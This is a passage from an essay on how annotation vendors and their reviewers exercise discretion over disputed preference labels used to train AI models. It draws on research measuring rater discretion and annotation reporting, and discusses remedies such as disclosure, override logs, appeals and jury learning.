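A good reply to all this is that organisations delegate judgment all the time. No guidelines can rank every pair of rules for every prompt, and a client that insisted on approving each hard case would end up rating the data itself. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare raters to judges, who must apply general principles to cases nobody foresaw. They quote the legal scholar Aharon Barak, who argued that "society cannot attain the rule of law without a measure of discretion". On this view, an analyst who rules on the sermon needs no more personal authority than a civil servant who interprets a regulation, provided the ruling stays within limits and someone can review it.

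Buyl and colleagues argue that legitimate discretion requires a clear framework for applying principles, openness about how decisions are made, human review, and a way to change course after feedback. A client could let the vendor's staff decide what "gratuitous" means but require them to escalate any conflict between the two rules. It could also require a record of each ruling, inspect a sample of contested overrides, and have the vendor relabel old items when the client disagrees with a ruling.

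The comparison with courts has limits, which Buyl and colleagues discuss. Legal precedent builds up slowly, so other judges have time to correct a bad decision. A preference in training data can spread to millions of conversations as soon as the developer releases the model. Each rating also seems too minor to deserve attention, although thousands of them may settle how a model treats religious satire. These are reasons to review delegated decisions earlier and more often than a court would, but they don't show that delegation is wrong. A bounded ruling by an analyst may even be better than leaving raters to settle the question by chance, because it treats similar prompts alike and gives the client a definite decision to reject.

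### Measuring discretion

Buyl and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much discretion raters have and how they use it. For each pair of answers, the researchers check which answer, if either, each principle on a list favours. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other. They conflict if some favour one answer and some the other, and they are indifferent if none favours either. A rater needs no discretion when there is consensus, and the researchers call a choice that goes against it "arbitrary".

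They applied this to the harm-related part of Anthropic's 2022 data and to data from the *Safe RLHF* project. Neither project had published a full list of principles, so they borrowed 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, an effort to draw up chatbot rules with public input. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favoured.

The principles conflicted on only 15 to 20% of pairs. Where they agreed, the raters' recorded preference contradicted them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data. In the *Safe RLHF* data, the figure was 14% for overall preference, 14% for safety and 20% for helpfulness. Closer supervision could explain the lower rates in *Safe RLHF* by making raters more consistent, but the prompts and the questions also differed between the datasets.

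These rates partly reflect agreement with GPT-4o, which produced the consensus, so they don't measure carelessness. When GPT-4o itself chose between the answers in Anthropic's data, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16% for DeepSeek-V3. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on GPT-4o, and that deciding whether an answer respects a single principle can itself take discretion. In the sermon example, GPT-4o might find that a principle against cruelty favours the refusal and that no other principle applies. If a rater preferred the sermon because satire keeps powerful people in check, that choice would then count as arbitrary.

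The method is more informative about conflicts, because it counts how often raters favor each principle over another. In Anthropic's data, they most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle won every time. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. That order would count against the sermon, although it comes from conversations in which raters were trying to provoke harmful answers.

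Models didn't always rank the principles in the same order as the raters. Buyl and colleagues measured this by comparing the order of each pair of principles. The order differed for 14% and 21% of pairs in two reward models they had trained on Anthropic's data, and for 35% and 37% in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they hadn't trained. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that vendors should check how a general-purpose model weighs one principle against another before letting it overrule raters.

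A vendor could use the same method to study its own reviewers. It would calculate the ranking once from the raters' original labels and again from the labels it delivered, using the same principles and the same judge both times. If free speech ranked lower in the delivered data, the vendor's quality control would have caused the change. The vendor can only make this comparison if it keeps the original labels.

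### What published research reports

Even in academic work, readers often can't tell what happened to disputed labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The researchers used a language model to extract the details and tested it on 72 other tasks that people had coded by hand.

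Papers reported some filtering or quality control after collection for 28.1% of tasks from 2018 to 2021 and for 23.9% from 2022 to 2025. They gave no method for settling disagreements for 77.4% of the earlier tasks and 75.6% of the later ones. Some of those tasks had one rater per item or averaged the ratings, so these figures don't measure concealment. Majority voting was the most common method reported. Experts settled disagreements in about 2% of all tasks, and only 14 of the 2,667 tasks kept the spread of raters' opinions as the final label.

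Kunilovskaya and colleagues don't treat a paper's failure to mention a check as proof that there was none. Their hand-coded sample also suggests that some papers are hard to interpret. Two people who read the same papers agreed only weakly on whether the papers described filtering (alpha = 0.19). Papers reported where the raters came from for about 90% of tasks. Readers can therefore usually learn who gave the first judgments, but much less often who made the final decisions.

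*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which described human annotation or validation. Among datasets for which adjudication was relevant, 46% had no clear account of it, 34% used majority voting, and 14% had a person make the final choice. Of the papers with human annotation, 15% reported filtering data, most often based on agreement between raters, and 13% reported removing raters for poor work. Klie did all the coding alone, with repeated checks. The proportion without a clear method is lower than in the newer survey mainly because Klie and colleagues counted only datasets with several labels to reconcile.

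Both teams think reporting is worse in the field as a whole than in their samples. Neither sample represents commercial data. Researchers publish to persuade reviewers who can ask about methods, while vendors answer to clients under confidential contracts. Miceli and colleagues had to sign non-disclosure agreements protecting client information before they could begin fieldwork at two vendors. Vendors may well keep better internal records than academics do, since clients can demand them, but the public can't see those records.

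### Disclosure and other remedies

The easiest remedy is to disclose who made the final decisions. Miceli and colleagues propose that a dataset's documentation include answers to questions such as who decided that labels were correct and "Who resolved discrepancies in the annotation process?" The answer could name a role instead of a person. For example, "A quality analyst at the vendor ruled on religious satire without consulting the client" would tell a buyer that the sermon's label didn't come from the raters, but not how many labels the ruling changed.

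Such records take time to keep, and companies may regard parts of them as trade secrets. Miceli and colleagues argue that records would also benefit vendors by protecting them in disputes with clients, helping with legal duties to explain automated decisions, and preserving knowledge when experienced staff leave. They want clients to share the work, since clients write the instructions. But some clients may prefer not to know; an intern at the company in Sofia thought clients would favour a vendor that "doesn't ask too many questions".

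Publishing each rater's original label alongside the final one reveals much more, and Klie and colleagues recommend it so that others can study the disagreement. The dataset on prejudice against East Asians does this, so later users can undo its experts' decisions. Raters' privacy needs protection if their backgrounds are published too. Storage costs almost nothing, but collecting several judgments per item costs more. When only one rater judges each item, as in most of InstructGPT's comparisons, the original label can show that the rater was overruled but not whether other raters would have disagreed.

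A log of overrides can show whether a reviewer leans one way. Suppose raters label 60% of items like the sermon request "comply" and 40% "decline", and a reviewer changes 20 of those labels. If the reviewer had no leaning, about 12 of the changes should be from "comply" to "decline". The chance of 17 or more would be under 2%, so a manager who found 17 would have good reason to examine them. The log is more useful if reviewers record their reasons, because "breaks the rule on offence" and "the rater clicked the wrong button" justify very different responses. If reviewers override 5% of 100,000 labels and spend a minute on each reason, the extra work takes about 83 hours. Hurried staff might select the same stock reason every time, so someone would have to read a sample. The case for logs rests more on arithmetic like this than on trials at vendors.

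Accepting several gold answers protects careful raters who hold a minority view, but on a two-way choice like the sermon, it means no answer can be marked wrong. A vendor could instead ask for a short explanation and grade whether the rater understood both rules, whichever answer they chose. That would distinguish a thoughtful refusal from a random click, but staff would have to read the explanations and might grade those they agreed with more generously. The closest test is Guerdan and colleagues' comparison of automated judges, in which allowing for several reasonable answers led to a better choice of model, though the same may not be true of tests for people.

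Appeals would let a rater challenge an override before it becomes final. Their effect depends on how often raters use them. If raters appeal one override in ten and win half the time, the vendor reverses only 5% of its overrides. Raters who are paid by the task lose money while they appeal, so the vendor would have to pay them for time spent on reasonable appeals. Disputed value questions should go to the client if the aim is to reproduce the designers' judgment. But the vendor shouldn't overrule raters on value questions at all if the aim is to learn what they themselves think, and an appeal would then only correct a mistake in the project's design.

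A more ambitious approach is to choose openly whose judgments count. Coyne cites jury learning, which Gordon and others introduced in 2022. It models each rater in a dataset, and the developer specifies which people or groups should determine the result, and in what proportions. Suppose 70% of secular raters and 30% of devout raters would comply with the request for a sermon. A pool that is three-quarters secular gives the same 60% in favour as before. A jury with equal numbers of each gives 50%, and one that is three-quarters devout gives 40%.

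Jury learning needs enough judgments from each rater to predict their views, and information about their backgrounds, which some people will not want to give. It can also make a system look worse on ordinary tests. Gordon and others found that properly counting the labels of minority groups lowered the measured performance of a classifier for toxic comments, which they took to mean that no classifier can satisfy everyone. The developer still decides who sits on the jury, but that choice is now a stated proportion that a client, a regulator or a rater can dispute. A reviewer's private preference would have had the same effect on the sermon without being disclosed.
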